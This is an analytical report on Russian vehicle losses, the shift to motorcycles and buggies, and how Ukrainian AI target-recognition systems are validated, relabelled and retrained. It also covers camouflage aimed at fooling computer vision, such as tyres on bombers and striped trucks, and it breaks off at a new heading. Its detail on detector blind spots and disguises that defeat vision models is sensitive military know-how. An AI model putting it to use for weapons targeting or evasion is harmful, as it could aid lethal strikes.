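The armour figures for 2022 to 2024 come from Euromaidan Press' *Russia now loses more soldiers than it recruits*, and the figures for other vehicles in those years come from the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *russian army suffers record losses in military vehicles* (2025). The 2025 totals come from ArmyInform's *Enemy losses for the year* (2026). The last row is the difference between the 1 January totals in Ukrinform's *Russian army loses 1,060 troops, 36 artillery systems in war against Ukraine* (2026) and the totals in the Ministry of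 Defence of Ukraine's *Total russian combat losses in Ukraine as of December 5, 2026* (2026).

These are one side's estimates, and they include damaged vehicles. According to Euromaidan Press, 36% of the tanks and 39% of the armoured fighting vehicles had been confirmed by June 2026. The third line is harder to interpret because the General Staff doesn't split it by type. It could include a motorcycle, a saloon car and a fuel tanker 100 km behind the front. Ukraine has also stepped up its strikes on Russian supply routes this year, so many of the 112,974 vehicles were probably trucks that never went near an assault. The table shows a clear move away from armour, but the ratio of 34 to 1 doesn't describe the mix of vehicles in a typical attack.

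Lists based on photographs have the opposite weakness. Oryx's *Attack On Europe* (2022), the best-known of them, accepts only losses with photo or video evidence and leaves out civilian vehicles, so it records fewer losses when troops replace armoured vehicles with cars, even if they lose just as many. Euromaidan Press' *Russia parked the tanks in 2025* (2026) gives figures from Warspotting, another open-source group, which recorded 26 Russian vehicle losses a day in 2022, 10 in 2023, 16 in 2024 and fewer than 8 from about May 2025. The General Staff's figures for 2025 average 15 armoured vehicles and 109 other vehicles a day. Someone who used only the photographic record might conclude that Russian vehicles were disappearing from the front, when there were probably more of them than ever for a detector to recognise.

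The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine also counts drone strikes that units have confirmed on video. In 2025 it recorded 62,000 hits on light vehicles and 29,000 on heavy ones, a ratio of about 2 to 1. A tank under an improvised armour shell can absorb dozens of hits, so heavy vehicles must have made up a smaller share of the targets than of the hits.

Trench Art's *Scooters, Bikes, Cars and Golf Carts* reports a sharper change, with unarmoured vehicles rising from 25% of Russian losses in spring 2024 to 90% a year later, but it gives no source or method. In the General Staff's totals, the unarmoured share was already 34% in 2022, then 63% in 2024 and 88% in 2025. These totals are consistent with the 90% but make the 25% doubtful, so the change was probably less sudden.

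### Reports from single assaults

Only reports from individual battles separate motorcycles from cars. According to Kyiv Post, a Ukrainian National Guard brigade repelled a large attack near Pokrovsk on 17 April 2025, and the Ukrainian side claimed 96 motorcycles and 21 armoured vehicles. Euromaidan Press' *Russia starts using civilian cars with extensive anti-drone protection in Donetsk Oblast* (2025) describes a Russian attack near Bahatyr that month with 18 motorcycles and 10 civilian vehicles fitted with anti-drone protection. After two days of assaults around Vilne Pole, another brigade claimed 70 motorcycles and 60 "other vehicles and heavy equipment", a figure that Trench Art's *150 Russians Attacked in Southern Donetsk, Mostly on Motorcycles* repeats without a breakdown.

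Buggies appear in smaller numbers. Militarnyi's *Edelweiss Brigade Repels Russian Motorcycle Assault, Captures Prisoners* reports three alongside 13 motorcycles. In early December 2025, Russian troops tried to enter the village of Hryshyne in buggies, according to the 7th Rapid Response Corps' *Motorized Assault on Hryshyne Repelled*. A later attack there used 13 vehicles, four of which got into the village before Ukrainian troops stopped them. Motorcycle attacks continued into 2026, and RBC-Ukraine's *Motorcycle assault ends in disaster as Ukrainian forces repel Russian troops* covers one from April.

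All these reports come from Ukrainian units that had just beaten off an attack, so they omit groups that got through or that drones did not detect. They still show that a single assault can include several kinds of vehicle, and that motorcycles can outnumber armour by more than four to one.

### Why the units changed

One explanation is a shortage of armoured vehicles. Janovsky, the analyst behind the Oryx list, estimates that Russia builds about 900 new infantry fighting vehicles and armoured carriers a year and has been losing about 2,400, according to Euromaidan Press (2026). Since 2022, the army has made up the difference with about 6,000 old vehicles from storage, and it has now almost emptied those stores.

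Shortage can't be the whole explanation, because Russia has kept tanks back. Euromaidan Press writes that Russia's tank force is larger than before the war and that almost none of the new tanks go to Ukraine. Vivdych (2026), in *Six Eiffel Towers' worth of steel*, cites an analyst who wrote in October that a Russian storage base was filling up with T-90Ms. On this view, the army changed its vehicles because drones made armour a poor way to cross open ground. A column of carriers is easy to spot from the air, and one hit on a full carrier can kill a squad that would be several small, fast targets on motorcycles. The Express Tribune's *Russia boosts motorcycle and quadbike tactics in Ukraine conflict* describes Russian soldiers training on motorcycles in groups of two or three, and quotes a Ukrainian commander saying that riders could advance very quickly and get behind the lines.

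The riders suffer heavy casualties for this speed. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine destroys Russia's motorcycle meat waves daily* explains that the attacks continue because heavier vehicles follow if one group reaches a position and digs in. Russia also took about 29% more ground in 2025 than in 2024 while using less armour, although much of the fighting was in towns, which favour infantry.

Both explanations are probably right, with shortage mattering more for troop carriers and choice more for tanks. The difference is important for anyone training a detector, because a choice can be reversed. The total in the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Total russian combat losses in Ukraine as of August 25, 2026* (2026) allows a comparison of this year's losses up to and after that date. Armoured fighting vehicle losses rose from an average of 5.8 a day to 8.7, while tank losses fell from 3.4 a day to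 2.5. Developers who dropped armour from their training data to make room for motorcycles would be taking a risk.

### Motorcycles in a few pixels

A motorcycle is roughly 2.1 metres long and 0.8 metres wide, so from above it covers about a fifteenth of the area of a T-72's hull. When the hull is 45 pixels long in the image, the tank covers about 1,000 pixels and the motorcycle about 70, measuring 13 by 5. When the hull is 15 pixels long, the motorcycle is four or five pixels long and less than two wide. Many detectors make their finest predictions on a grid with one cell for every 8 by 8 pixels, so the whole motorcycle fits inside a single cell that is mostly grass or mud.

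Small boxes also leave less room for error. If a detector puts its box two pixels too far right and two too far down, the overlap with the correct box is 0.77 for the larger tank, which easily counts as a hit. The same mistake on the 13-by-5-pixel motorcycle gives an overlap of 0.34, which counts as both a miss and a false alert, even though an operator would see the box on the motorcycle. This rule accounts for some of detectors' low scores on small objects.

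From above, the rider hides much of the motorcycle. A labeller can draw one box around both or a separate box around each. If two teams label the same footage differently, the model learns from contradictory examples. A detector trained to recognise people but not motorcycles may label the rider "infantry", which is correct but omits that this soldier can cover a kilometre in a minute.

Movement makes a motorcycle easier for a person to notice, but a detector that treats each frame separately can't use it. Video still gives the detector more chances, since a motorcycle in view for ten seconds appears in about 300 frames and a single good detection may be enough for an alert. But a detector that misses the motorcycle once will often keep missing it, because the motorcycle is about the same size in every frame and crosses similar ground. If the misses were independent, even a detector with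 a recall of 5% per frame would almost certainly find it.

### What ZIR can report

The targeting module ZIR is one of the few with a published list of target types, which includes infantry, cars and tanks. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian company develops AI for UAVs that automatically detects and strikes targets* (2024) gives the same eight entries as CSIS, except with "vehicles" instead of "civilian automobiles". Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Developers Develop AI-Driven Automatic Guidance System for Kamikaze Drones*, based on an interview with the developer, also lists eight entries but calls them seven types, so two may share a class.

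None of the three lists includes motorcycles, quad bikes or buggies. ZIR may still recognise them, because CSIS presents its list as examples and the company may have added classes since. But if the list is complete, ZIR can correctly label a van as a minivan and a saloon car as a civilian automobile, while it can only mislabel a motorcycle or miss it.

A home-built buggy is likely to match no single class well. It has a car's wheels and size, but an open frame instead of a roof, with soldiers and their kit in view. Many detectors score each class separately, so a buggy might get 0.35 for car, 0.2 for armoured vehicle and 0.15 for infantry. With a threshold of 0.5, the operator would not be shown the buggy at all. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 would make it appear, but mislabelled as a car.

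Ordinary tests won't reveal this gap. If developers have no buggy class, their validation set has no buggy labels, and no score falls when the detector misses a buggy. The General Staff's daily count had a similar gap. It had no line for ground robots until 3 May 2026, although they had been at the front before then. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine just added a new line to its Russian-losses ledger* (2026) reports that the line began at 1,306. By 5 December it had reached 3,306.

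Developers can add a narrow class, such as "buggy", or a broad one, such as "light vehicle". A narrow class needs many pictures of vehicles that builders make in small numbers with no common design. Developers can pool pictures of buggies, quad bikes and motorcycles for a broad class, but an operator who gets a "light vehicle" alert knows less about the target.

Smaller vehicles also have to be closer before a model can recognise them. According to Militarnyi, ZIR recognises targets at 150 to 800 metres, depending on their type. With the same camera, a 2.1-metre motorcycle at 240 metres appears as long as a 7-metre tank at 800 metres. A drone closing at 100 km/h would reach the tank 29 seconds after first recognising it, but would reach the motorcycle in less than nine, even if the model had been trained equally well on both.

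### The same detector with a different mix

A change in the mix of vehicles is a label shift, and its effect on overall recall is easy to calculate. If wₖ is the share of class k among the vehicles and rₖ is the detector's recall on that class, overall recall is:

R = Σ wₖ rₖ

The following example uses invented recall values and two invented groups of 100 vehicles. Recall here is the share of vehicles that the detector finds and classifies correctly.

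| Class | Recall | Older mix | Found | Newer mix | Found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 0.8 | 30 | 24 | 5 | 4 |
| Armoured carriers | 0.8 | 50 | 40 | 15 | 12 |
| Cars and vans | 0.7 | 15 | 10.5 | 25 | 17.5 |
| Motorcycles and quad bikes | 0.4 | 5 | 2 | 45 | 18 |
| Buggies | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 3 |
| All vehicles | | 100 | 76.5 | 100 | 54.5 |

Overall recall falls from 76.5% to 54.5%, although no single class has become harder to recognise. The attack near Pokrovsk involved 96 motorcycles and 21 armoured vehicles. With the same recall for each class, the detector would find 55 of those 117 vehicles, or 47%.

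Some common ways of reporting results would hide the fall. The plain average of the five recall values is 0.6 for both groups, because it gives tanks and motorcycles equal weight regardless of how many there are of each. A detector without a buggy class would do even worse on the newer mix, correctly identifying 51.5 of the 100 vehicles. But if the validation set also lacked buggies, it would omit ten of those vehicles, and the developers would report 51.5 out of 90, or 57%.

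The mix of vehicles also determines which improvement raises overall recall most. Raising recall on motorcycles from 0.4 to 0.6 adds one percentage point in the older group and nine in the newer one. Raising recall on tanks from 0.8 to 0.9, perhaps by recognising them better under turtle shells, adds three points in the older group and half a point in the newer one. By this measure, motorcycles now matter far more than turtle shells. A commander may still care more about one missed tank than ten missed motorcycles, and would then want each class weighted by importance as well as frequency.

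The calculation makes the Ukrainian defence ministry's figure for Avengers harder to interpret. The figure was 70% in 2025 and again in August 2026, while armour's share of Russian losses fell sharply. If the team tests on current footage with many small vehicles, a steady 70% could mean the models have improved a lot. If it still uses the same test images, the figure doesn't measure how well the models recognise the new vehicles.

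### Cars that could belong to anyone

An unmodified saloon car is easy for a detector to recognise as a car, since pictures of cars are plentiful. The difficulty is deciding whether the car is military, and Bayes' rule shows why a better model can't solve it:

P(soldiers | picture) = P(picture | soldiers) × P(soldiers) / P(picture)

If soldiers and civilians drive the same car models, a picture of the car is equally likely in either case, so it doesn't change the probability that the car carries soldiers. Suppose that 95 of every 100 cars on a track beside the front carry soldiers, but only 5 of every 100 in a town 30 km behind it. Based on location alone, the same grey hatchback then has a 95% chance of carrying soldiers on the track and a 5% chance in the town.

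Modifications can help distinguish military cars from civilian ones. The cars that attacked the Edelweiss Brigade in May 2025 had anti-drone cages and no doors or boot lids, according to Militarnyi. If 40% of military cars and 1% of civilian cars had a cage, seeing one would raise the probability that a car in the town carries soldiers from 5% to 68%. So an alteration that makes a car look less like the training images may make it harder to detect, but it can also make the car easier to identify as military once detected. The absence of a cage proves little, since most military cars in this example don't have one either.

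Even a clear sign of military use, such as a cage, doesn't show which side is using a car. Kyiv Post expected both armies to rely more on light vehicles, and a cage protects Ukrainian drivers as well as Russian ones. To tell the two sides apart, an analyst needs to know where the car came from, where it is going and which units are nearby, and most of that information isn't in the image.

Developers could still split the car class into "military car" and "civilian car", but test results might be misleading. If the military pictures came from strike videos and the civilian ones from towns, the model could learn to tell mud from asphalt. It could then score well on a validation set drawn from the same two sources and still classify a farmer's car on a dirt track as military.

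## What Ukrainian developers report about relabelling and retraining

The Avengers team had to rebuild its training data two years before the first turtle tank appeared. Its models had been trained on footage from roadside cameras, but after the Russian retreat from the north in 2022, the new footage came from drones.

According to CSIS, which gives the fullest account of the team's work, the amount of footage had grown enormously. After the switch, the team concentrated on what it needed to keep producing new models: labelling rules, a large shared dataset and a protected environment where outside developers could train models. CSIS doesn't report how long the switch took or how badly the old models did on drone video.

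### A common dataset and many small models

In 2022 no commercial product could classify Russian equipment in drone footage. The team wanted models that would help analysts label footage, but it could not train them without footage that was already labelled, so people had to do much of the early labelling by hand. The ministry had too few people for this, so volunteers and teams from private companies helped.

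The Avengers team wrote common standards to keep the labels from all these groups consistent. According to CSIS, the standards include resolution, season and metadata. The team calls the result a "universal military data set", which developers can filter for, say, winter footage from a certain altitude. If the labels also recorded modifications, a developer could find and count every tank under a metal shell within minutes. CSIS doesn't mention a tag for modifications, though its list of what the standards cover is incomplete.

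The team and its partners train many small models on this dataset, each for one kind of footage, such as video from a particular drone or satellite images. CSIS reports that these are much more accurate on drone footage than a single large model. They also run on cheap chips, and developers can retrain them quickly. But developers may have to add each new kind of vehicle to every model. A turtle tank that fills a quarter of the frame in video from a low-flying quadcopter may be 20 pixels long in video from a fixed-wing drone, so the quadcopter images are of limited use for training the fixed-wing model.

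Companies also train models outside the ministry's system. The developers of the targeting module ZIR used open-source data, and other companies use footage from their own missions or from social media. People post many pictures of strange vehicles, so a company that relies on social media may get many images of turtle tanks but few of plain vans.

### Tanks under nets in the validation set

The team also built a validation set that shares no content with the training data. According to CSIS, the set for a model trained to detect a specific Russian tank includes images of the tank in other colours, camouflaged, hidden in bushes and under an anti-drone net. The developers evidently expected changes in appearance to cause errors and wanted to measure those errors.

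With such a set, measuring the effect of a net is simple. If a model finds 85 of 100 bare tanks and 60 of 100 similar tanks under nets, filmed from similar distances, the nets lower its recall by 25 percentage points. The team has probably made such comparisons, but CSIS gives no scores from them, for nets or any other modification.

CSIS writes that the validation set gives accurate assessments of false positives. Measuring these requires pictures of things that a model could mistake for a disguised tank, such as barns, haystacks under nets and piles of scrap, because pictures of disguised tanks mainly show which tanks the model misses. CSIS describes the set only briefly, so it may well include pictures of these lookalikes.

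A validation set can test a model only on the disguises the set contains. A set from 2023 could have included tanks under nets and roof grilles, but hardly any under the full metal shells of "turtle tanks". Unless the team added shelled tanks later, its test scores can't show how many the model misses. The same is true of buggies if the set has no buggy labels. CSIS's examples include neither shells nor motorcycles.

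### Who can train on the data in 2026

The dataset has since become the core of Avengers Labs, a platform where companies train their own models. In August 2026 the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine said the dataset held 5 million labelled frames, most of them from DELTA, and that the team keeps adding new data useful in combat.

Five million labelled frames would make only 46 hours of continuous video at 30 frames a second. Ritters (2026), in *Ukraine is now the world's AI war lab*, reports that Ukraine has opened more than two million hours of combat drone footage to its allies and adds more than five terabytes a day. RNZ (2024) carried a Reuters story with the same figure of two million hours, but for OCHI, a non-profit system that gathers video from over 15,000 drone crews. The figure in one report may have come from the other. Even if the true figure were a tenth of that, there would be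 far more video than labelled frames.

The labelled frames come from many different flights. *How Ukraine's Exclusive War Data Trains AI*, published by the state-run outlet UNITED24 Media, mentions "tens of thousands" of combat flights, which works out at between 50 and 500 frames from each. Taking so few frames from each flight is sensible because neighbouring ones are almost identical, but a vehicle in view for only a few seconds may be missing from the dataset.

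An interview in LB.ua (2026) names two main channels through which manufacturers get data: Avengers and Brave1 Dataroom, a platform run by the state's defence technology cluster. The Dataroom is the less useful of the two for recognising tanks and motorcycles. *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*, a statement by Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, describes visual and thermal images of aerial targets, especially Shahed attack drones. The ministry's *Smart weapons* also confirms that the platform focuses on intercepting aerial targets. Access to the Dataroom therefore does not mean that a company can retrain its models on turtle tanks. For Avengers Labs, the ministry says only that the "first" companies have signed licences.

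The ministry lists tanks, artillery, air defence systems, infantry and aerial targets among the contents of Avengers Labs. It doesn't mention motorcycles, buggies or civilian cars, but the list probably only gives examples. It also omits trucks, and a dataset of Russian equipment without them would be very odd.

A company that wants access applies to the ministry, which checks the company's owners and managers for Russian ties and sanctions. Once it has a licence, the company sends its training and validation code to the platform, where the training takes place. Yurii Myronenko, the ministry's inspector general, told UNITED24 Media that developers cannot copy or extract the data. According to CSIS, a manufacturer can ask for footage that matches its drone's camera, resolution and altitude.

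Livingstone (2026), in *Ukraine's deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies*, reports that the ministry also anonymises the data and delays their release to avoid endangering soldiers who are still fighting. She doesn't say how long the delay is, but it could matter more than any of the technical steps to a company that needs pictures of a vehicle that first appeared last week. The ministry's own developers presumably don't have to wait.

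### From the first sighting to a new model

No official account describes an update from start to finish, but the way detectors learn determines most of the order of the steps. The durations in the examples below are invented unless they have a citation.

Before developers can retrain a model, someone has to notice that it is failing. This was easy with the first turtle tank, which was widely seen online within hours, but nothing alerts anyone when a model misses a motorcycle. VEZHA, DELTA's video service, makes the problem slightly worse because it ranks feeds by activity. If a model doesn't recognise the only vehicles in a feed, the feed may rank lower, and fewer people will be watching when they pass. Analysts could catch more of these failures by regularly checking a random sample of low-ranked feeds.

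The team then needs footage of the new vehicle. One day's intake of five terabytes is roughly 2,500 hours of video at 2 gigabytes an hour, and watching it all would take more than 300 people on eight-hour shifts. A detector that doesn't recognise the vehicle is little help in finding the right clips. Analysts' notes are more useful, because VEZHA's operators log what they see along with screenshots.

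Collection time depends mostly on how common the vehicle is. A team that wants 200 different examples would have enough in ten days if drones filmed 20 new motorcycles a day. If they filmed one new tank with a dandelion umbrella each week, the team would need almost four years, so it would have to accept far fewer examples. More frames of the same vehicle are a poor substitute. A three-minute clip has 5,400 frames, but they all show the same tank and shell in the same field, and a model trained on them could learn to recognise the field instead of the tank.

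Before labelling starts, the team has to decide what to call the vehicle. If it still calls a tank under a shell a "tank", labellers only need to work on the new pictures. Adding a new class, such as "buggy", takes much more work because the old training images may already contain unlabelled buggies. The training procedure treats anything without a label as background, so the model would be rewarded for finding buggies in the new images and penalised for finding them in the old ones. To prevent this, someone has to go back through the old images. At five seconds a frame, checking all 5 million would take about 7,000 hours, or 17 working days for a team of 50. A team in a hurry could check only the frames where buggies are likely, or leave the old frames out.

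Labelling new pictures can be quick by comparison. The American-funded broadcaster RFE/RL quotes an estimate that a classifier would need thousands of images of painted vehicles to learn to recognise them. At a minute per image, labelling 3,000 images takes 50 hours, or one working day for seven people. Models that suggest boxes speed up the labelling of ordinary vehicles, but they are least reliable on newly modified ones. Disagreements over labels take longer to settle, especially between volunteers and companies who have never met.

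Training a small detector on a few thousand extra images typically takes hours on a modern graphics processor. Developers mix in older pictures so that the model doesn't get worse at recognising bare tanks. Delays in retraining may come from a lack of computing power or of people with AI experience, and the Institute for the Study of War reported in June 2025 that Ukraine was short of both. A team with a dozen small models to update also has to train and check each one.

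Rare vehicles also make it hard to test the retrained model, because developers can't use the same pictures for training and testing. All the frames from one clip must go into either the training set or the test set, or the model will be tested on images almost identical to those it trained on. A team with footage of 20 turtle tanks might train on 15 and test on five. If the new model finds four of the five, its measured recall is 80%, but its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 28% to 99%. The developers then have to choose between waiting for footage of more turtle tanks and releasing a model whose performance is still very uncertain.

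How long a retrained model takes to enter use depends on where it runs. The Avengers models that analyse video in VEZHA run centrally, so the team only has to replace a model once for all feeds. A model on a drone has to be small enough for a cheap computer, and someone has to load it on to each drone. Many of these drones are single-use and reach the front in batches. If a unit holds a four-week supply and uses the oldest drones first, a model that the factory starts installing today won't be used for four weeks, unless soldiers update the stock themselves. The supply chain can add more time. For example, The Fourth Law supplies its guidance module to dozens of drone manufacturers, each with its own production schedule.

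An update for a common vehicle that fits an existing class, such as a van with a cage on it, could plausibly pass through all these steps on a central server in a week or two. A rare vehicle without its own class could take months, mostly to find examples. These are estimates based on the structure of the task, since the ministry and the companies have not published the times.

### One week, for sound

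The only published duration close to a retraining time is for Zvook, which uses microphones instead of cameras. Its network listens for drones, missiles and aircraft over about 20,000 square kilometres of Ukraine. When a new type of drone or other weapon appears, the team needs about a week to collect enough recordings to train a model on its sound, according to CSIS. The team then updates all the stations' software remotely.

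The one-week figure for drones probably does not apply to vehicles. A factory-made drone sounds much the same on every flight, whereas every turtle tank has a different shell. Many microphones can also record the same drone in one night. The microphones are fixed, so the team doesn't have to deal with new camera angles or targets that shrink to a few pixels. A new type of drone is a clear category, which leaves little room for disagreement about its class.

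Even for sound, the week covers only collecting data. Training, testing and the remote update take more time, which CSIS doesn't specify. Zvook's figure is better evidence that collection can be the slow part than of how long an update takes.

Two other durations in the sources also measure something other than relabelling and retraining. CSIS reports that integrating ZIR into a new type of drone takes several weeks to a month, but most of that time goes to fitting and adjusting hardware. UNITED24 Media's *What Can Ukraine's Battlefield AI Do?* (2026) says that a technology can go from an idea to real-world testing within weeks. The claim covers Ukrainian defence technology as a whole, and a model still needs more work after a first test before it works at the front.

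### What an overall 70% can hide

The ministry's main evidence that its models keep up is its report that they detect 70% of targets, now across more than 100,000 drone video streams a month. It has not broken this figure down by type of vehicle, so the figure is almost no help in judging how well the models detect modified vehicles.

Suppose that modified vehicles make up 10% of all targets. Overall recall is then:

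0.7 = 0.9 × (recall on ordinary targets) + 0.1 × (recall on modified vehicles)

If modified vehicles make up 10% of targets, a detector with an overall recall of 70% could be finding all of them or none. Its recall on ordinary targets would be 67% in the first case and 78% in the second, and both are plausible. An overall recall of 70% would prove that the detector found some modified vehicles only if they made up more than 30% of targets.

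Recall also depends on how the ministry counts the targets that the model missed. If analysts count these by watching the same video, a vehicle disguised well enough that they miss it too is left out of the calculation, so its disguise doesn't lower the published figure. For example, if 100 tanks cross the area and 20 are so well hidden that nobody sees them, a model that finds 56 of the other 80 will have a reported recall of 70%, although it found only 56% of the tanks.

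The 70% may also be an old figure that the ministry repeated. In 2026, *Smart weapons* gave the same 70% and 2.2 seconds per detection that the ministry had reported in 2025. The models, the footage and the Russian vehicles had all changed in the meantime, so a new test would be unlikely to produce the same result to a tenth of a second.

News coverage adds little to this because the journalists are working from the ministry's statements. In the Janes news item *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification*, Rozouvan (2026) attributes the 70% figure to the ministry. Britain's interest in the data is better evidence that the dataset is valuable, but it doesn't show how well the current models recognise any particular vehicle.

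An earlier official figure has a similar limitation. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, in *Kateryna Chernohorenko*, a 2024 statement named after a deputy minister, reported that Avengers detected 12,000 units of enemy equipment a week. The figure doesn't show how many units the models missed or how often they counted the same tank twice.

### Claims about camouflage

The same 2024 statement comes closest to an official account of retraining for disguised vehicles. According to the statement, the ministry's developers continue to train the model on new data, which improves detection even in difficult cases such as tanks camouflaged in forests. It doesn't include how much detection improved, how many images the developers used or how long they took. Branches and forest cover are also much older problems than metal shells, and a model that can detect tanks under foliage may not detect them under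 metal shells.

CSIS similarly reports that Ukrainian engineers frequently retrain their models on new operational data to deal with decoys and camouflage, but its study is not entirely consistent about how well this works. In the summary, CSIS presents AI as a counter to decoys and camouflage that can deceive the human eye. Later, it calls decoys and camouflage one of the most pressing challenges for target recognition and says that they confuse algorithms as well as people. Both statements can be true of different models and disguises, but the frequent retraining suggests that the problem remains.

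*How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (Euromaidan Press, 2026) reports a more recent statement by the ministry that its software for long-range drones uses geometry, surface texture and heat to tell real equipment from decoys. An improvised shell built over a tank can change all three, so software trained to reject objects that don't look like tanks could reject a real one. It is not known whether this happens, and the developers could prevent it by adding tanks with these shells to the training data as real targets.

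### How far to trust the accounts

Nearly everyone who has described these updates stands to gain from making them look good. The ministry wants companies and allied governments to join Avengers Labs. The manufacturers that CSIS interviewed sell drones and guidance modules. In dev.ua's *We did something we never dreamed of in 2022*, Maksym Korzhenevskyi, who led the creation of Avengers and now runs a private technology company, said that some of its models were "perhaps the best in the world", but he gave no test results.

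Korzhenevskyi explained that during the early work nobody could have promised the ministry a certain level of performance for a certain budget, because the team was testing hypotheses and did not know which would succeed. The same is presumably true of retraining, since a team can plan to label 3,000 pictures by Friday but can't know beforehand whether that will be enough.

The most critical account comes from a Ukrainian drone manufacturer cited by the Institute for the Study of War. After testing machine vision for almost two years, the manufacturer in May 2025 called the technology "raw" and its performance on front-line drones mediocre, and reported trouble following moving targets. This deserves weight because people seldom criticise a technology they are working on without some reason, but the account is a year and a half old and concerns small attack drones, not the larger models that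 analyse video in VEZHA. By 2026, *Smart weapons* counted more than 70 AI and computer vision systems in use and over 200 companies making AI-enabled drones. The technology has spread widely, but a drone can count as AI-enabled even if it only follows a target chosen by its pilot.

Secrecy makes it harder to judge how well Ukrainian models cope with new disguises. Publishing which disguises defeat the models and which don't would help Russian workshops decide what to build. When RFE/RL asked Brave1 about new Russian camouflage, a spokesperson said that Ukraine was continuously adapting but declined to give specifics. Korzhenevskyi likewise refused to discuss the military project he liked most because the enemy was watching closely. Developers would have reason to keep quiet whether they had solved the problem of turtle tanks in a week or had been struggling with it since 2024, so an outsider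 can infer very little from their silence.

These accounts show that Ukrainian developers expect vehicles to change, test their models on some modified ones and retrain often. None gives the date when a model learned to recognise turtle tanks, motorcycles or buggies, or how long that took. Other accounts may, since foreign and Ukrainian companies that make recognition software, such as Helsing and Saker, also give interviews. Dating such a change would require at least two measurements on the same kind of vehicle, one before retraining and one after.

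## Disguises aimed at computer vision, from tyre-covered aircraft to striped trucks

Unlike cages and turtle shells, tyres on parked bombers and stripes on supply trucks do little to stop a warhead, so they make most sense as attempts to confuse software. The striped trucks were first photographed in late May 2026. There is plenty of evidence about them for the next two weeks, but very little after that.

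### Tyres on bombers

Russian ground crews began laying tyres on parked bombers around August 2023. Newdick (2026), in *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*, reproduces a satellite photograph from 28 August that shows a Tu-95MS strategic bomber with tyres on its wings and the top of its fuselage. The bomber was parked at Engels-2, a base about 300 miles (480 km) from Ukraine that Ukrainian drones had attacked many times. The first satellite pictures were too low-resolution to show what the covering was, according to The War Zone's *Russia Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Aerial Attack*.

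The War Zone argued that the tyres were more likely a defence against missiles that find their target by matching images, though some observers thought they might give a little physical protection against small drones. Near the end of its flight, an image-matching missile compares stored pictures with the view from its own camera. As The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024) explains, Ukraine had received Storm Shadow and SCALP-EG cruise missiles with infrared cameras. At about the time the tyres appeared, it began using a land-attack version of its own Neptune missile, reportedly with a similar camera. Rubber warms and cools differently from aluminium, so tyres could break up a wing's heat image as well as its daylight image.

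A year later this explanation got support from Schuyler Moore, then the chief technology officer of US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East. At CSIS's panel discussion *AI and Advanced Technologies in the Fight* on 13 September 2024, she said that with tyres on the wings, "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane". The War Zone took this as confirmation of the Russian motive. But in the remarks it quotes, Moore describes an effect on models, without citing a Russian source or saying how much worse the models did.

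Her main concern was response time. She wanted a model's users to be able to label new pictures themselves when they notice such a change, and then have the model retrained. If that takes six months, she said, the enemy can replace the tyres with something else the next day and break the model again.

By October 2024, crews at Olenya, a base inside the Arctic Circle, had put up to 20 tyres on each wing of their Tu-95MS bombers, according to DroneXL (2024), which cites The Barents Observer. If each tyre is a metre across, 20 of them cover about 16 square metres, or roughly a tenth of one wing. The aircraft's outline stays intact, so a model that relies on it should still recognise the plane. The tyres would mainly affect models that rely on surface detail.

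Ukraine attacked some of these aircraft on 1 June 2025 in Operation Spiderweb, using small drones it had smuggled close to several Russian air bases. An Associated Press report carried by This Is Tucson describes video of drones flying over and under aircraft, some covered in tyres, and satellite photographs showing seven destroyed bombers at one base. The Council on Foreign Relations mentions reports that Ukraine trained some of the algorithms on Russian aircraft in its museums. Those aircraft were presumably not covered in tyres.

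The attack doesn't show that the tyres failed to confuse software, because human operators and software flew the drones together. Ukraine's security service said AI kept a drone on its planned route if the signal dropped. It is unclear whether any drone had to recognise a bomber without an operator's help, and a person watching the video could easily have recognised one under tyres.

Russian forces also painted silhouettes of Tu-95s on the tarmac at Engels-2 and the outline of a submarine at a naval base. These painted decoys can lower a detector's precision by setting off false alerts, whereas tyres can lower its recall by making it miss real aircraft.

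### The Hornet and the campaign against supply trucks

The striped trucks appeared during a Ukrainian campaign against Russian supply routes. In *Inside Ukraine’s AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines* (Altman, 2026), an officer of the First Corps Azov, part of Ukraine's National Guard, explains the reasoning behind the campaign. Close to the front, supplies travel in a soldier's backpack. Further back they travel in cars, then trucks, then long-haul lorries and trains, so each hit destroys more cargo. Russia also has a much larger area to defend far from the front.

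Azov began using modified drones for these attacks in January or February 2026. President Volodymyr Zelensky said on 5 May that strikes at ranges of more than 20 km had quadrupled between February and April, according to Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* (2026), a copy of a France 24 report. In *The Russian Military Has Started Repainting Military Equipment "under Zebra Color"* (2026), the Belarusian opposition news site Charter 97 cites an open-source count of more than 60 trucks burned on two highways in three weeks of May.

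The Hornet, one of the main drones in the campaign, is a polystyrene aircraft with a 2.2-metre wingspan and a warhead of up to 4.5 kg. Perennial Autonomy, an American company owned by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, makes it for a reported $6,000 apiece. The company publishes no specifications, so Shumlianskyi (2026), in *American Hornet*, relies largely on Russian examinations of wreckage. He dates its first use in Ukraine to spring 2025. RFE/RL says spring 2026, but the Azov officer said in June 2026 that his corps had been receiving Hornets for almost a year, so the earlier date is probably right.

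In a typical attack, the drone flies up to 200 metres above a road, filming with two daytime cameras. When the software recognises objects, it shows their types on the operator's screen, and the operator chooses which one to attack. The drone then locks on and dives at up to 200 km/h. RFE/RL describes this as a "choose-and-forget" sequence that could let one person oversee several drones at once.

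Paint is most likely to matter before the operator chooses a target. After that, the drone only has to follow the same truck from one frame to the next, and bold stripes may make this easier. Shumlianskyi says the cameras can acquire a target at an average distance of 300–500 metres. At a cruising speed of 110 km/h, the drone covers that distance in 10 to 16 seconds, which is about how long the operator has to spot a truck that the software misses.

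The Azov officer said the drones can also recognise and attack a target without an operator, but his corps leaves the decision to a person. A spokesperson for Brave1, Ukraine's state defence technology cluster, told RFE/RL that a human authorises every strike. Perennial Autonomy declined to discuss the piloting system with France 24. It is therefore unclear how much the campaign depends on automatic recognition, and so how much the paint could have disrupted it.

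### Zebra stripes and swirls

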